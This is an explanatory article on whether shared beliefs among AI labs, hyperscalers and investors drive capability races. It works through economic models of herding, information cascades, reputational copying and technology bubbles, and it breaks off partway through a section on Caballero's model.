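# Correlated beliefs among AI labs and investors as a driver of capability races

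## The claim and four explanations of similar behaviour

A capability race is a competition among companies to build more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before their rivals do. The current race grew out of the AI boom of the early 2020s, when large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, became good enough to sell. OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and other companies soon put large sums into rival systems. These companies and their investors have tended to expect similar things from AI and to act on those expectations at about the same time. Correlated beliefs are expectations that move together across labs and investors, whatever the reason.

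The claim is that correlated beliefs drive the race through a chain of causes. Shared optimism raises investment, and investment and rivalry speed up development. Faster development leaves less time for testing and safeguards before people use a model or a more capable one arrives. The chain may also reinforce itself, since an impressive new model gives everyone another reason for optimism.

Any of these links can fail. A company can invest without much confidence. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta had committed up to $200 billion to AI infrastructure before anyone could tell him it would work, as Dina reported in *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work* (2026). The step from investment to speed depends on scaling laws, the fairly predictable relationship between the resources put into a model and its performance. But chips that serve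 existing customers do little directly for the next model. The step from speed to safety is logically the weakest, because a lab that builds models twice as fast could still test each one for three months. Speed shortens the safety timeline only if labs cut testing time to release earlier, or if the next model arrives before testers have understood the last one.

### The parties and what they can see

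Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, run very large cloud data centres. They spend heavily on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centres and power. Alphabet alone reported $51.4 billion of this capital expenditure for the third quarter of 2026, according to *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026). Chipmakers, above all Nvidia, sell the hyperscalers their hardware. Lenders and shareholders provide funding beyond what the companies earn.

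The roles overlap. Alphabet is a hyperscaler, owns a frontier lab, designs its own chips and rents them to Anthropic, a competitor. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a cycle in which a hyperscaler buys a stake in a lab, the lab spends the money on computing, mostly from the same hyperscaler, and the rising cost of training helps to justify a higher valuation at the next funding round. This is a form of circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own customer's purchases. Counting the hyperscaler's investment and the lab's order for computing as two separate signs of confidence in AI may therefore count the same money twice.

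Nearly everyone involved in the AI build-out can observe what others do, but far fewer can observe their reasons. Labs see one another's releases and published test scores, though not the models that rivals keep in-house. Shareholders, lenders and rival hyperscalers see each hyperscaler's spending every quarter. In late October 2026 Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 13% after its quarterly report, and Subhani describes pressure on chipmakers' shares and rising borrowing costs as investors questioned the wider build-out.

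### Four reasons to act alike

The most ordinary explanation is that everybody reads the same public evidence. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, call this "spurious herding": people facing similar decisions with similar information make similar choices. If interest rates jump, many investors will sell shares without needing to watch each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma regard the outcome as efficient because nobody has ignored information. But the evidence itself can be misleading. Some labs may engage in benchmark chasing, which means working to raise a published test score by more than general ability justifies. Everyone who trusts the score will then be too optimistic, even if nobody copies anyone else.

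Herding is following what others do instead of acting on one's own information. Under Bikhchandani and Sharma's definition, an investor herds if she would have stayed out on her own judgement but invests because she sees others investing, or the reverse. This can be sensible, since other people may know something she doesn't, but it can also go badly wrong. In their example, 20 of 100 investors think a project is worthwhile and 80 do not. If the first few to decide are among the 20, some of the doubters will change their minds and join, and most of the hundred may end up investing in a project they would have rejected had they pooled what they knew. In an information cascade, which economists have modelled formally since the early 1990s, each successive person rationally ignores private information because earlier choices outweigh it.

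A manager may also copy others without learning anything from them. In reputational herding, she copies because being wrong alone would hurt her reputation more than being wrong along with others. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market can rationally ignore substantive private information and copy one another, even though this is worse for society. Pay can have a similar effect. A fund manager whose bonus shrinks when she trails a stock index has a reason to hold what the index holds, which means holding many AI companies if the index does.

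The remaining explanation is strategic response, in which a firm matches a rival because the rival's action changes the firm's own payoff, not because it reveals information. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes hyperscalers' capital expenditure as partly defensive, since a cloud company that stops investing may lose business customers and its partnerships with labs. The pressure is greatest in a contest, where every entrant pays its costs and only one or a few win the prize. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, said of investment that "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Her remark could reflect a fear of falling behind, or just knowledge of how long a data centre takes to build.

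Strategic response complicates the claim about correlated beliefs, because a firm can match its rival's spending while privately doubting that the spending will pay off. In that case, shared optimism isn't driving the race, and correcting the firm's beliefs would not slow it down. Hoffman (2026), in *Hyperscalers won’t stop spending until shareholders make them*, therefore looks to shareholders to restrain spending.

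Rivalry also does not always push firms in the same direction. In the model in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (Bustamante and Frésard, 2017), a rival's new capacity lowers the price both firms can charge, which is a reason to build less. Matching a rival's investment makes sense only if a firm would lose more by falling behind than it would from the lower price.

This four-way division is close to the usual one in economics. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, likewise distinguish effects on payoffs, reputation and learning from others, and Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sort theories of business imitation into those based on information and those based on rivalry. The explanations come apart when one imagines changing a single thing:

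| Explanation | A rival spends more, but its move carries no new information | One large firm drops out | Firms' private information becomes more alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same public evidence | No change | No change, unless public news caused the exit | Choices become more alike |
| Herding | No change | Others reconsider, in case the firm knew something | Copying weakens, since a rival's move teaches less |
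| Reputational herding | Managers still move towards the rival | Most stay while the crowd stays; exits speed up once leaving is respectable | Copying strengthens |
| Strategic response | Firms still respond, because their payoffs have changed | Firms recalculate: less to match, but perhaps more to win | No direct change |

The last column is the least obvious. In Bustamante and Frésard's model, a firm gives less weight to a competitor's investment when it already knows most of what the competitor knows. Shared information has the opposite effect when people herd for the sake of their reputation. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which people herd more when experts have highly correlated information, and less when their own reputation is already high. Its test compared stock analysts who had won awards with runners-up of similar ability, and the results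 were broadly consistent with the model.

Similar behaviour probably has different causes in different groups. Bikhchandani and Sharma consider investors' direct effects on one another's payoffs a minor cause of herding in financial markets, except in special cases such as bank runs. Strategic response is therefore a weaker explanation for fund managers, though a plausible one for labs and hyperscalers. Lenders may be closer to the bank-run case, because if one refuses to renew a loan, the others become less likely to be repaid.

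### The reflection problem

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google all now design their own AI chips. Perhaps the others saw Google's chips and concluded that Google had good reason to design them. Perhaps each company looked at its bill from Nvidia and decided independently to design its own. Or perhaps each feared competing against a rival with cheaper computing. Any of these explanations would account for all four companies designing chips.

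The economist Charles Manski, who named this difficulty, asked in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) when a researcher who observes a group's behaviour can infer that the group's average behaviour influences its members. His later lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), explains the problem with a mirror. Someone who knew nothing of optics would see a person and their reflection move almost simultaneously. The image might cause the person to move, the person might cause the image to move, or some outside force might move both. Watching for longer does not help, because every further movement fits all three explanations. The observer needs knowledge from another source to choose among them.

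For AI, that outside knowledge starts with who is watching whom. Manski showed that inference is impossible without prior information on who belongs to each reference group. Even with that information, the prospects for inference depend on how the variables that define the groups relate to those that directly affect behaviour. It isn't obvious whether Meta's reference group is the other hyperscalers, the frontier labs, or both. For financial markets, Bikhchandani and Sharma suggest first subtracting the effect of public news. Any remaining similarity may indicate herding, but it is hard to tell which kind without data on what people expected.

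In some industries, a careful research design can show whether firms are learning from their competitors or from common evidence. Bustamante and Frésard studied more than 6,000 public firms between 1996 and 2011. A firm's investment had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40 with that of its competitors. They predicted each competitor's investment from that of unrelated companies in the same city. For a furniture maker in Austin with a competitor in Boston, these could be Boston shoe manufacturers, which share local business news with the competitor that the Austin firm presumably can't see. If the Austin firm still responds to the predicted investment, it is learning from its competitor and not from common evidence. When competitors' investment rose by one standard deviation, the average firm raised its own by 10%. The effect vanished when the researchers replaced the true competitors with random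 firms from the same cities. It was stronger among smaller firms with less precise information, and in concentrated industries. The published version, Bustamante and Frésard (2021), reports the pattern across a large majority of sectors.

That is decent evidence that firms in general react to one another's investment. The method would be hard to apply to frontier AI, though, because it requires competitors that do not share local information, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

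Another approach is to ask whom firms follow. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (Asaba and Lieberman, 1999) applied it to Japanese soft drinks. A maker of edible oils introduced the first honey drink in 1985, the much better-known Suntory followed in 1986, and 28 firms introduced one in 1989. Firms that copy to learn should follow larger competitors, whose moves seem better informed, while firms that copy because of rivalry should match firms like themselves. Asaba and Lieberman found that firms entered brand-new categories after larger competitors had, but tended to mimic firms with similar resources in established categories. The two motives would be harder to separate in frontier AI. The Japanese industry had hundreds of product launches a year and manufacturers of very different sizes, whereas frontier AI has only a handful of companies, and the best-informed firm to follow is usually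 also the closest rival.

Researchers can reach firm conclusions about AI if they assume enough, but Manski warns that an inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger. He recommends measuring people's expectations directly instead of guessing them from behaviour. For labs and investors, this makes forecasts, surveys and internal records more informative than more charts showing that their spending rises together. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because better public tests would help if everyone is relying on the same flawed evidence, but would do little for a lab that already doubts its own plans and is spending because its rival is.

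### Capability expectations and payoff expectations

"Optimism about AI" can refer to capability expectations, which are beliefs about what AI systems will be able to do and when, or to payoff expectations, which are beliefs about how much money AI will earn, when, and for whom. Capability expectations can be right even if payoff expectations are wrong.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives a simplified condition for a hyperscaler's investment to pay in a given year:

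AI revenue ≥ (capital expenditure ÷ L) + operating costs + r × K

Here L is the useful life of the equipment in years, K is the capital invested, and r is the cost of capital, the annual return that lenders and shareholders require. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, runs it for $10 billion a year and pays 10% for its capital. It needs $40 billion of AI revenue a year. If better chips make the equipment obsolete after three years, the company needs about $53 billion a year. The investment may then lose money even if the models are as good as the company hoped.

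Investors who agree that AI will be important can still disagree about who will profit from it. Leicht points out in *Bubble Politics* that they can only buy things that roughly track AI's importance, such as chips or shares in particular companies, and that some of these bets exclude one another. Some investors bet that a few countries will run AI systems for the whole world, while others bet that every country will need its own computing capacity. Some back the developers of general models, while others back companies that build products on top of those models, which may later offer the same features themselves. Each investor's opinion may be reasonable, but the prices they pay can still add up to more than their investments could be worth in any single future.

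That would be a bubble, a period in which prices exceed what a sober estimate of the asset's future income would justify. Over-investment, a related term, means spending above the level that would be best for the industry or for society, depending on the economist's model. Both can happen even if the technology works as well as expected. The dispute between the investment bank Jefferies and Porat was about payoffs. Jefferies warned that the most likely outcome of the boom was massive destruction of American capital, and Porat answered the warning, as Shontell reported in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* (2026).

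A falling share price is therefore poor evidence that AI progress has stalled. Alphabet's shares fell in October 2026 after a quarter in which its cloud revenue doubled, because investors were worried about cash. Equally, a model that beats every forecast does not show that the people who paid for it will get their money back. The causal chain depends on both kinds of belief, because payoff expectations bring in much of the money while actual capabilities determine what safety testers have to deal with. Leicht expects progress to survive a crash, partly because most of the funding for the next few years of computing is already committed. If that is right, a collapse in payoff expectations would give the testers little extra time, at least at first.

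## Models of herding

People can copy one another into a mistake even if each of them reasons correctly. Economists' models of herding show how this happens, how often to expect it, and what conditions the copying needs to start and to last. Those conditions fit some decisions about AI much better than others.

### How an information cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model, and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar one the same year. Investors decide one after another whether to back a project, which is equally likely to be good or bad. A good project gains as much as a bad one loses. Each investor has a private signal, such as the result of her own research, and sees earlier investors' decisions but not their signals. Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time,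 and an investor who finds the evidence exactly balanced flips a coin.

Ada decides first. If her signal is good, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(good project) = (0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.7

so she invests. After a bad signal the probability is 0.3 and she declines. Ben can therefore read Ada's signal from her choice. If she invested and his own signal is good, he puts the probability at 84% and invests too. If his signal is bad, it cancels hers, the probability returns to 50%, and he flips the coin.

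Now suppose that both have invested and that Cleo's signal is bad. She knows that Ada had a good signal. Ben either had a good signal or had a bad one and won the toss, so he would invest with probability 0.85 if the project were good (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) and 0.65 if it were bad (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5). Cleo combines these with her own signal:

P(good project) = (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 × 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.7) ≈ 0.57

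She invests despite her bad signal, and she would also have invested with a good one, so Dev, who comes next, can't tell from her choice which signal she had. He is in the same position she was, so he invests too, and so does everyone after him.

If the project is good, Ada and Ben both invest with probability 59.5% and both decline with probability 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they split, their choices cancel out, and Cleo and Dev decide as if no one had chosen before them. The chance of eventually ending up in a wrong cascade is therefore 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%. For a bad project, the probabilities of both investing and both declining swap, so the chance of a wrong cascade is the same.

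Watching others helps an investor a little, since one who ignored everybody else would err 30% of the time. But a majority vote of three independent signals errs about 22% of the time, and a vote of nine only about 10%. A thousand investors who decide in sequence err more often than three who share their signals and vote.

Cascades also start quickly. In this example, the chance of getting through four decisions without one is less than one in twenty. The order of the signals matters as much as their number, since two good signals followed by two bad ones lead everyone to invest, while the same four in reverse lead everyone to decline. With weaker signals, copying others is hardly better than deciding alone. Bikhchandani and Sharma calculate that when signals are right 55% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong 43% of the time, compared with 45% for a lone investor.

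The 25% error rate assumes that undecided investors flip a coin. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the field by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), instead assumes that they follow their own signals. Ben's investment then always reveals a good signal, and the error rate falls to about 16%. Neither number is an estimate for a real market. The more robust result is that the private information of almost everyone after the first few investors goes unused.

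Cleo could prevent some of this waste by declining, which would show later investors that she had seen a bad signal. But she has no reason to, because she would bear the cost and they would get the benefit. Overconfident investors overrate their own signals and act on them, which unintentionally gives later investors information that a more modest person would not have revealed.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

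Everyone in a cascade can work out how little information is behind it. Before looking at his own signal, Dev puts the chance of a good project at 75%, which is what Ada's and Ben's choices justify. The thousandth investor also starts at 75%, because the 997 investments after Ben's added no information.

Suppose a public report then suggests that the project is bad. An investor whose own signal is also bad had put the chance of success at 57%, so any report that is right more than 57% of the time lowers her estimate below 50%, and she declines. If the report is only modestly accurate, investors with good signals still invest. Choices then depend on private signals again, so others can learn from those choices. A public report can therefore break a cascade that millions have joined, even if it is less reliable than a single investor's own research.

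The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues also models a thousand decisions by people whose own signals are right 75% of the time. Without public information, they end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal over the run raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. The paper gives a New Mexico village as a possible real case. Hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, and the share of 84 growers who planted it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3% because the villagers decided the corn tasted worse. This looks like a cascade reversing, but the growers could taste the corn themselves, so it could also be ordinary learning.

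Public information can do harm if it comes too early. Suppose a report that is right 71% of the time appears before Ada decides. She trusts it slightly more than her own signal and follows it, and so does everyone else. They now err 29% of the time, compared with 25% without the report. A prominent benchmark score published before anyone has invested could have this effect, as could a well-known investor who moves first and whose judgement is only a little better than other people's. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones.

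### Copying to protect a reputation

Cleo wants the project to make money, whereas the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model want employers to think they are skilled. One manager, the leader, decides whether to invest, and another, the follower, decides after seeing the leader's choice. Neither the managers nor their employers know who is skilled. Skilled managers receive the same informative signal, while the others receive noise. Employers later see both choices and the project's outcome, and revise their opinion of each manager.

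Suppose that half of all managers are able, that an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and that the other managers' signals are no better than a coin toss. A project is as likely to be good as bad. The leader invests, but the follower's signal is bad. If employers assume that each manager acted on her own signal, they will put the chance that the follower is able at:

| Follower's choice | Project turns out good | Project turns out bad |
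|---|---|---|
| Invests with the leader | 65% | 46% |
| Declines alone | 13% | 53% |

Being wrong alone hurts the follower's reputation far more than being wrong along with the leader, which barely hurts it. Two able managers would have seen the same thing, so a disagreement is evidence that at least one of them is not able. When her signal conflicts with the leader's, the follower thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad. Declining would give her an average rating of 33%, against 56% for investing, so she invests. Employers who realise that followers always copy will learn nothing from her decision to invest and will keep their rating at 50%, which is still better for her than 33%.

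Scharfstein and Stein believed that this kind of herding required able managers to make correlated errors. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed in a 2000 comment on Scharfstein and Stein's paper that in general it does not. In the symmetric version of the model, the requirement holds only if success and failure are initially exactly equally likely. If people initially think success is more likely, a follower may copy a leader even though their signals are independent, because employers rate her by whether her choice matches the outcome.

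A fund manager who follows another manager's lead can lose her clients money. Suppose the leader's good signal and the follower's bad one cancel, leaving a 60% chance that a project succeeds, and that it would gain $10 million if it succeeds and lose $20 million if it fails. The project loses $2 million on average, but the follower backs it anyway because she will probably turn out to have been right. Widespread optimism about AI could encourage the same herding, without any shared mistake about the technology, if investors judge fund managers by how often they are right and pay too little attention to how much they lose when they are wrong.

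Listed companies face a related pressure from their share price. In a model by Brandenburger and Polak, managers who care about the current price make the choice that investors favour, even if the managers have better information. Investors' prior view can prevail no matter how many well-informed firms face the same decision. More information is wasted this way than when profit-maximising firms herd.

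Investors who plan to sell soon have another reason to conform. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein showed in *Herd on the Street* that speculators with short horizons may all study the same information, even if it has nothing to do with the asset's real value, because they profit only if others act on it before they sell. A speculator who could hold the asset forever would instead look for facts that others had missed. A fund that hopes to sell its stake in a lab at the next funding round could reasonably care more about the test scores that impress other funds than about the lab's prospects in ten years.

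### What happens when prices move

Ada, Ben and Cleo could all invest on the same terms, but in a stock market Ada's purchase would have raised the price for Ben. Suppose a share will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, its price starts at 50, and signals are again right 70% of the time. When Ada buys, a dealer infers that her signal was good and raises the price to 70. If Ben's signal is bad, he values the share at 50 and sells. If it is good, he values it at 84 and buys. His beliefs are the same as in the earlier example, but his trade now reveals his signal, so no cascade can start. *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that this holds as long as traders have private information about only one thing, the effect of some event on the asset's value.

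The protection weakens if the dealer does not know whether there has been an event. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) describes a version in which the dealer thinks there is a 15% chance of an event. If one has occurred, 95% of traders have a private signal about it. The dealer suspects that most purchases carry no information, so under the paper's pricing formula the price rises only from 50 to 54 after one purchase and to 58 after two. A trader with a signal knows that there has been an event and that earlier buyers very probably had signals too. If her signal is bad, she values the share at 49 after one purchase and sells. After two, she values it at 69 and buys at 58, against her own signal. The herding is temporary because the price keeps rising slowly until traders act on their private signals again.

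Avery and Zemsky found that herding of this kind need not distort prices, because they move less in response to trades made during a herd. Herding can do more harm when traders don't know how good one another's information is. As Bikhchandani and Sharma explain, poorly informed traders may then mistake one another for experts and bid up the price together. Shares in Nvidia and Alphabet trade all day, which should protect them from a simple cascade. It protects them less from this confusion, because someone who sees a fund buying cannot tell whether its managers know something about an unreleased model or have just read the same news.

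The size of this effect in ordinary trading is uncertain, but one estimate is fairly small. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, Cipriani and Guarino fitted a related model to New York Stock Exchange data and attributed an inefficiency of about 4% of the asset's value to mistaken herding.

### Counting the same evidence several times

Unlike the people in these models, those in a 2010 model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin don't realize that others copy. Each person assumes that everyone before her acted only on a private signal. She also sees exactly how confident each of them was, which rational people could use to work out every signal.

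Ben hears Ada's opinion and adds his own evidence. Cleo hears both opinions and treats Ben's as entirely new evidence, although it already includes Ada's, and so counts Ada's evidence twice. Dev hears all three and counts it four times: once from Ada, once from Ben and twice from Cleo. The number doubles with each further person, so the tenth person counts Ada's evidence 256 times.

Suppose that Ada and Ben have good signals, while Cleo, Dev and a fifth person have bad ones. If each signal is right 70% of the time, the five signals together imply a 30% chance that the project is good. The fifth person gives Ada's signal a weight of eight, Ben's four, Cleo's two, and Dev's and her own one each. She ends up 99.9% sure that the project is good, although most of the evidence, including her own signal, points the other way.

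Someone who counts the same evidence repeatedly becomes much harder to persuade than someone in a rational cascade, whose confidence stays at the modest level that two early choices can justify. A mildly discouraging report would change the minds of many people in a cascade but would barely affect her beliefs. Optimism that survives a run of bad news therefore looks more like repeated counting than a cascade, unless the optimists have strong private evidence.

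Less naive people can also go wrong. In a model by Aislinn Bohren that the 2021 survey also describes, people know that others sometimes copy but may misjudge how often. They can become certain of the wrong answer if they badly underestimate the copying. Those who badly overestimate it keep changing their minds forever, because they dismiss even a long record of agreement as imitation.

Circular financing makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once, because one hyperscaler's money appears in several places. News coverage of a deal, and other funds' enthusiasm about that coverage, can then be mistaken for further independent evidence.

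### Which AI decisions fit

A close match between a model and a real decision makes herding plausible but does not show that it occurred. The 1992 paper looked for cascades where people decide in sequence, combine private information with what they see others do, and learn more from actions than from talk. The AI industry broadly fits this description, since launches and spending are visible while most research results are not. Cascades can form even when people share some of their private evidence, and *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) extended this result to AI agents.

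The paper also looked for cases in which no penalty or direct effect on payoffs pushed people towards the same choice. AI labs are not such a case, because they are rivals. But rivalry can sometimes strengthen the argument for herding. If companies all build despite the effect on prices, they must have some other reason, which could be copying or the fear of falling behind.

A fund deciding whether to join a lab's funding round probably fits the cascade model best. The lead investor usually negotiates a price that the others can take or leave, so one fund joining does not raise the price for the next. The fund can often see who else has committed, but it cannot run the lab's experiments. Initial public offerings, in which a company first sells shares to the public, also have a fixed price. A study of them by Amihud, Hauser and Kirsh found that investors tended to demand either far more shares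 than were available or too few, with almost nothing in between, as one would expect if early orders determined later ones.

The cost of investigating a lab makes herding worse. If research costs anything in the basic cascade model, only the first investor will do any, because one more signal could not change the next investor's decision. A crowded funding round may then depend on one fund's research. The group is no more accurate than that fund alone, and it can be less accurate if later investors misread what the fund did. Large funds have some protection because they can demand confidential figures before they commit. A new round at a new price also gives everyone a chance to reconsider.

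The cascade model only partly fits a board's decision to approve a data centre. Rivals can see the decision, and the board will wait years to learn whether it was profitable, so a mistake could last. But companies also choose how much to spend, and rivals can infer something about their confidence from the amount. When people can adjust their choices smoothly to their beliefs, later observers can infer what they knew, and a cascade normally cannot form. Banerjee's model is an exception because only one exact choice earns anything. A yes-or-no vote on a single site therefore fits the cascade model better than a company's annual budget does.

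Reputation seems a better explanation for boards, whose members would find it easier to defend a wasted data centre if every competitor had built one too. Pressure from the share price could have encouraged spending while investors rewarded AI plans, but the fall in Alphabet's shares in October 2026 suggests that it may now discourage it. That pressure alone would not explain why a board kept building after such a fall.

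In some models, people choose when to act, and everyone waits until the best-informed person moves. She goes first because she has the least to learn from the others, who then follow at once. The rush to launch chatbots after ChatGPT roughly fit this pattern. But ChatGPT's popularity was also public evidence that people wanted such a product, so the rush would have made sense even if nobody had cared what OpenAI knew.

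Labs' own research decisions fit the cascade model least well. Researchers can often test an idea on a small model within days or weeks, and a strong enough result will outweigh any number of competitors' choices. A cascade lasts only while private evidence is too weak to outweigh those choices. If every lab trains its models in a way that doesn't work, one of them should find out fairly soon.

Experiments are less help with methods that nobody tries. The 2021 survey describes a model with two options, one that gains or loses 1 and another that gains or loses 2. Once anyone tries an option, everyone can see the result. If early signals favour the smaller option and it yields a gain, people may keep choosing it and never try the other, even if the other would have yielded twice as much. Labs could likewise be right that making language models larger works and still be wrong to neglect a different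 approach, because their experiments mostly test the approach they have already chosen.

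## Models of technology bubbles

Economists have built several models of booms and crashes in new technologies, which differ mainly in what investors believe and why they keep investing. In an information cascade, investors fund a project because others did. A technology boom can also start without any copying if investors share a prior, a belief they hold before the evidence comes in.

### Booms that look like mistakes afterwards

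One way to rule out copying is to model a market with only one investor. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) uses a "representative agent", a single investor who stands for everyone because everyone has the same beliefs and tastes. A new technology arrives, and she doesn't know whether it will make the economy more or less productive. Her prior for the productivity gain has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of four percentage points. A few small firms try the technology while she watches their profits. After eight years she decides whether to convert the rest of the economy, an irreversible step that uses up a tenth of its capital. At the start, the chance that she will convert it is only about 2%.

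Good news about the technology pushes the small firms' share prices up by raising their expected profits, but it also pushes them down by making economy-wide adoption more likely. While the technology is used only on a small scale, its failure would barely affect the investor's total wealth, so she hardly minds the risk. Once the whole economy is about to depend on it, she can't avoid the risk by holding other assets, so she will buy the shares only at a price low enough to compensate her. The effect of higher expected profits is stronger early on and the effect of risk is stronger near adoption, so prices rise and then fall.

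The investor never expects this fall. In 50,000 simulations, her average return was exactly what she had expected. But the technology was adopted in only about 2% of the simulations, and those are the ones a historian would study as technological revolutions. Adoption required a long run of unexpectedly good news, which first raised profits and then raised risk. The result looks like a bubble on a chart, even though the investor made no mistake and nobody could have predicted the crash.

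Pástor and Veronesi compared the model with the internet boom. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, and had lost the whole gain by October 2002. Its beta, a measure of how strongly it moved with the rest of the market, doubled between 1997 and 2002. The model predicts such a rise when a technology's risk spreads to the whole economy.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the original code and found that the crash depends on requiring the investor to decide on a preset date. Shortly before that date, a little good news can turn likely rejection into likely adoption, so the risk jumps. If the investor can adopt at any time, each piece of good news brings the expected adoption date slightly closer. The risk rises gradually, and under the original settings prices rise until adoption. Pástor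 and Veronesi had also reported a fall in this version, but it was in the ratio of the firms' market value to their book value (the accounting value of their assets), which falls because book value grows faster than the share price.

The data also fit the theory poorly, since it requires prices to fall while profits are still improving. In the dotcom crash, the profitability of internet companies fell along with their share prices. For AI companies, both rose through December 2025, even though one survey found about 70% of firms already using AI. Gutierrez and Ready conclude that if an AI bubble bursts, this mechanism is unlikely to be the reason. The fall in Alphabet's shares in October 2026 looks a little more like the predicted pattern, but it involved only one company, and investors' worries about cash explain it more simply. The original paper's point about hindsight still holds, because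 a rise and fall in prices does not by itself show that investors copied one another or behaved irrationally.

### Investors who know better

Levin (2006) explains in *Bubbles and Crashes* that a speculative bubble cannot exist if every trader is rational and starts from the same prior, even if some have better information. A rational buyer would wonder why anyone who expected a higher price was willing to sell. According to the usual argument, adding irrational optimists should not create a bubble either, because informed investors would sell to them until the price was right.

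Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, show why the informed investors might wait. In their model, a technology boom is justified at first, but prices keep rising after the real growth has ended because optimistic traders believe in a "new economy" that will grow at the same pace forever. Informed investors discover the overpricing one after another, and none of them knows whether she is early or late. The bubble bursts once enough of them have sold, or when it reaches a maximum size. Each would like to sell just before that, so she holds on until

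h > (g − r) ÷ β

An investor sells her shares only when h > (g − r)/β, where h is the chance per year that the bubble will burst, g is the growth rate of the share price, r is the interest rate on a safe asset, and β is the fraction of the price that a crash would wipe out. For example, if the shares grow 20 percentage points a year faster than a safe asset and would lose half their value in a crash, she sells only when the chance of a crash exceeds 40% a year.

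Suppose that the bubble collapses on its own when half the price is excess, which takes about three and a half years at this growth rate. Suppose also that the justified part of the boom had a 10% chance per year of ending, that informed investors discover the overpricing over five years, and that 60% of them must sell to burst the bubble. Under the paper's formulas, each of them keeps her shares for about seven months after she learns that they are overpriced. When the bubble collapses, 69% of informed investors know about the overpricing, more than enough to have burst the bubble, but only 58% have sold. If they had all found out within two years, they would have burst it after about 15 months.

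Abreu and Brunnermeier point to Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund and stayed in internet shares although he knew they were overvalued. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. The Tiger hedge fund refused to buy technology shares and had to close because its returns fell behind. Fund managers who expect to lose clients if they stay out of a boom have an extra reason to stay in, and Abreu and Brunnermeier note that adding this pressure to their model would not change the structure of their results.

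In this model, informed investors already believe that the price is too high, and a public announcement gives them a moment to sell together. News with little content can therefore cause a crash. A cascade, by contrast, breaks when public news changes people's minds about the project.

Abreu and Brunnermeier's model depends on a mistake shared by the optimists, and they leave the origin of that mistake to other research. The model does not require the informed investors to copy anyone. These investors respond strategically to one another because others' selling will lower the price. They learn from one another only that too few have sold so far to end the bubble. A fund that owns AI shares may therefore be as sceptical as one that has sold them.

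Investors may also buy overpriced assets without hoping to sell them before prices fall. *Technological innovation and real investment booms and busts* (DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, 2007) presents a model in which rational, cautious people put too much into a risky technology, sometimes so much that they should expect to lose money, because they will later compete with their peers for scarce goods. DeMarzo said in an article from Stanford's business school that "investors fear being poor when everyone around them is rich" (Stanford GSB, *Research*, 2007). Housing is the simplest example of this competition, because its price depends on what the neighbours can pay.

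Suppose everyone in a town has $100,000 and can invest in a technology that has a one in eight chance of paying seven times the stake and otherwise pays nothing. An investor loses 12.5% of her stake on average. If her neighbours each invest half their savings and win, they will have $400,000 each, and she will be able to bid only a quarter as much for a house as they can. If they lose, she will be twice as rich as they are. She may still join them, because losing any chance of a house would hurt her more than being able to outbid everyone would help her. Her neighbours face the same choice, so they can all end up making an investment that none of them would have made alone.

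In the model, over-investment increases with the technology's risk, which would help explain why investors crowd into new technologies in particular. A companion paper by DeMarzo, Kaniel and Kremer, *Relative wealth concerns and financial bubbles*, derives a similar result for financial assets, where people compete for future investment opportunities. They buy the risky securities even though the bubble is likely to burst.

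DeMarzo and his colleagues call this herding, but their investors match their peers because their peers' wealth changes what their own money can buy, not because they are learning from them. This behavior is closer to a strategic response, and better information about the odds would not stop it. The theory seems most plausible for individuals who live among the people getting rich from AI. It applies less obviously to the board of a hyperscaler, for which direct rivalry is a simpler explanation of over-investment.

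### How a mistaken valuation can leave lasting capital

A high share price gives a company a reason to invest. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models a boom in which investors are too optimistic about AI and share prices eventually fall, but the economy may keep the extra capital permanently.

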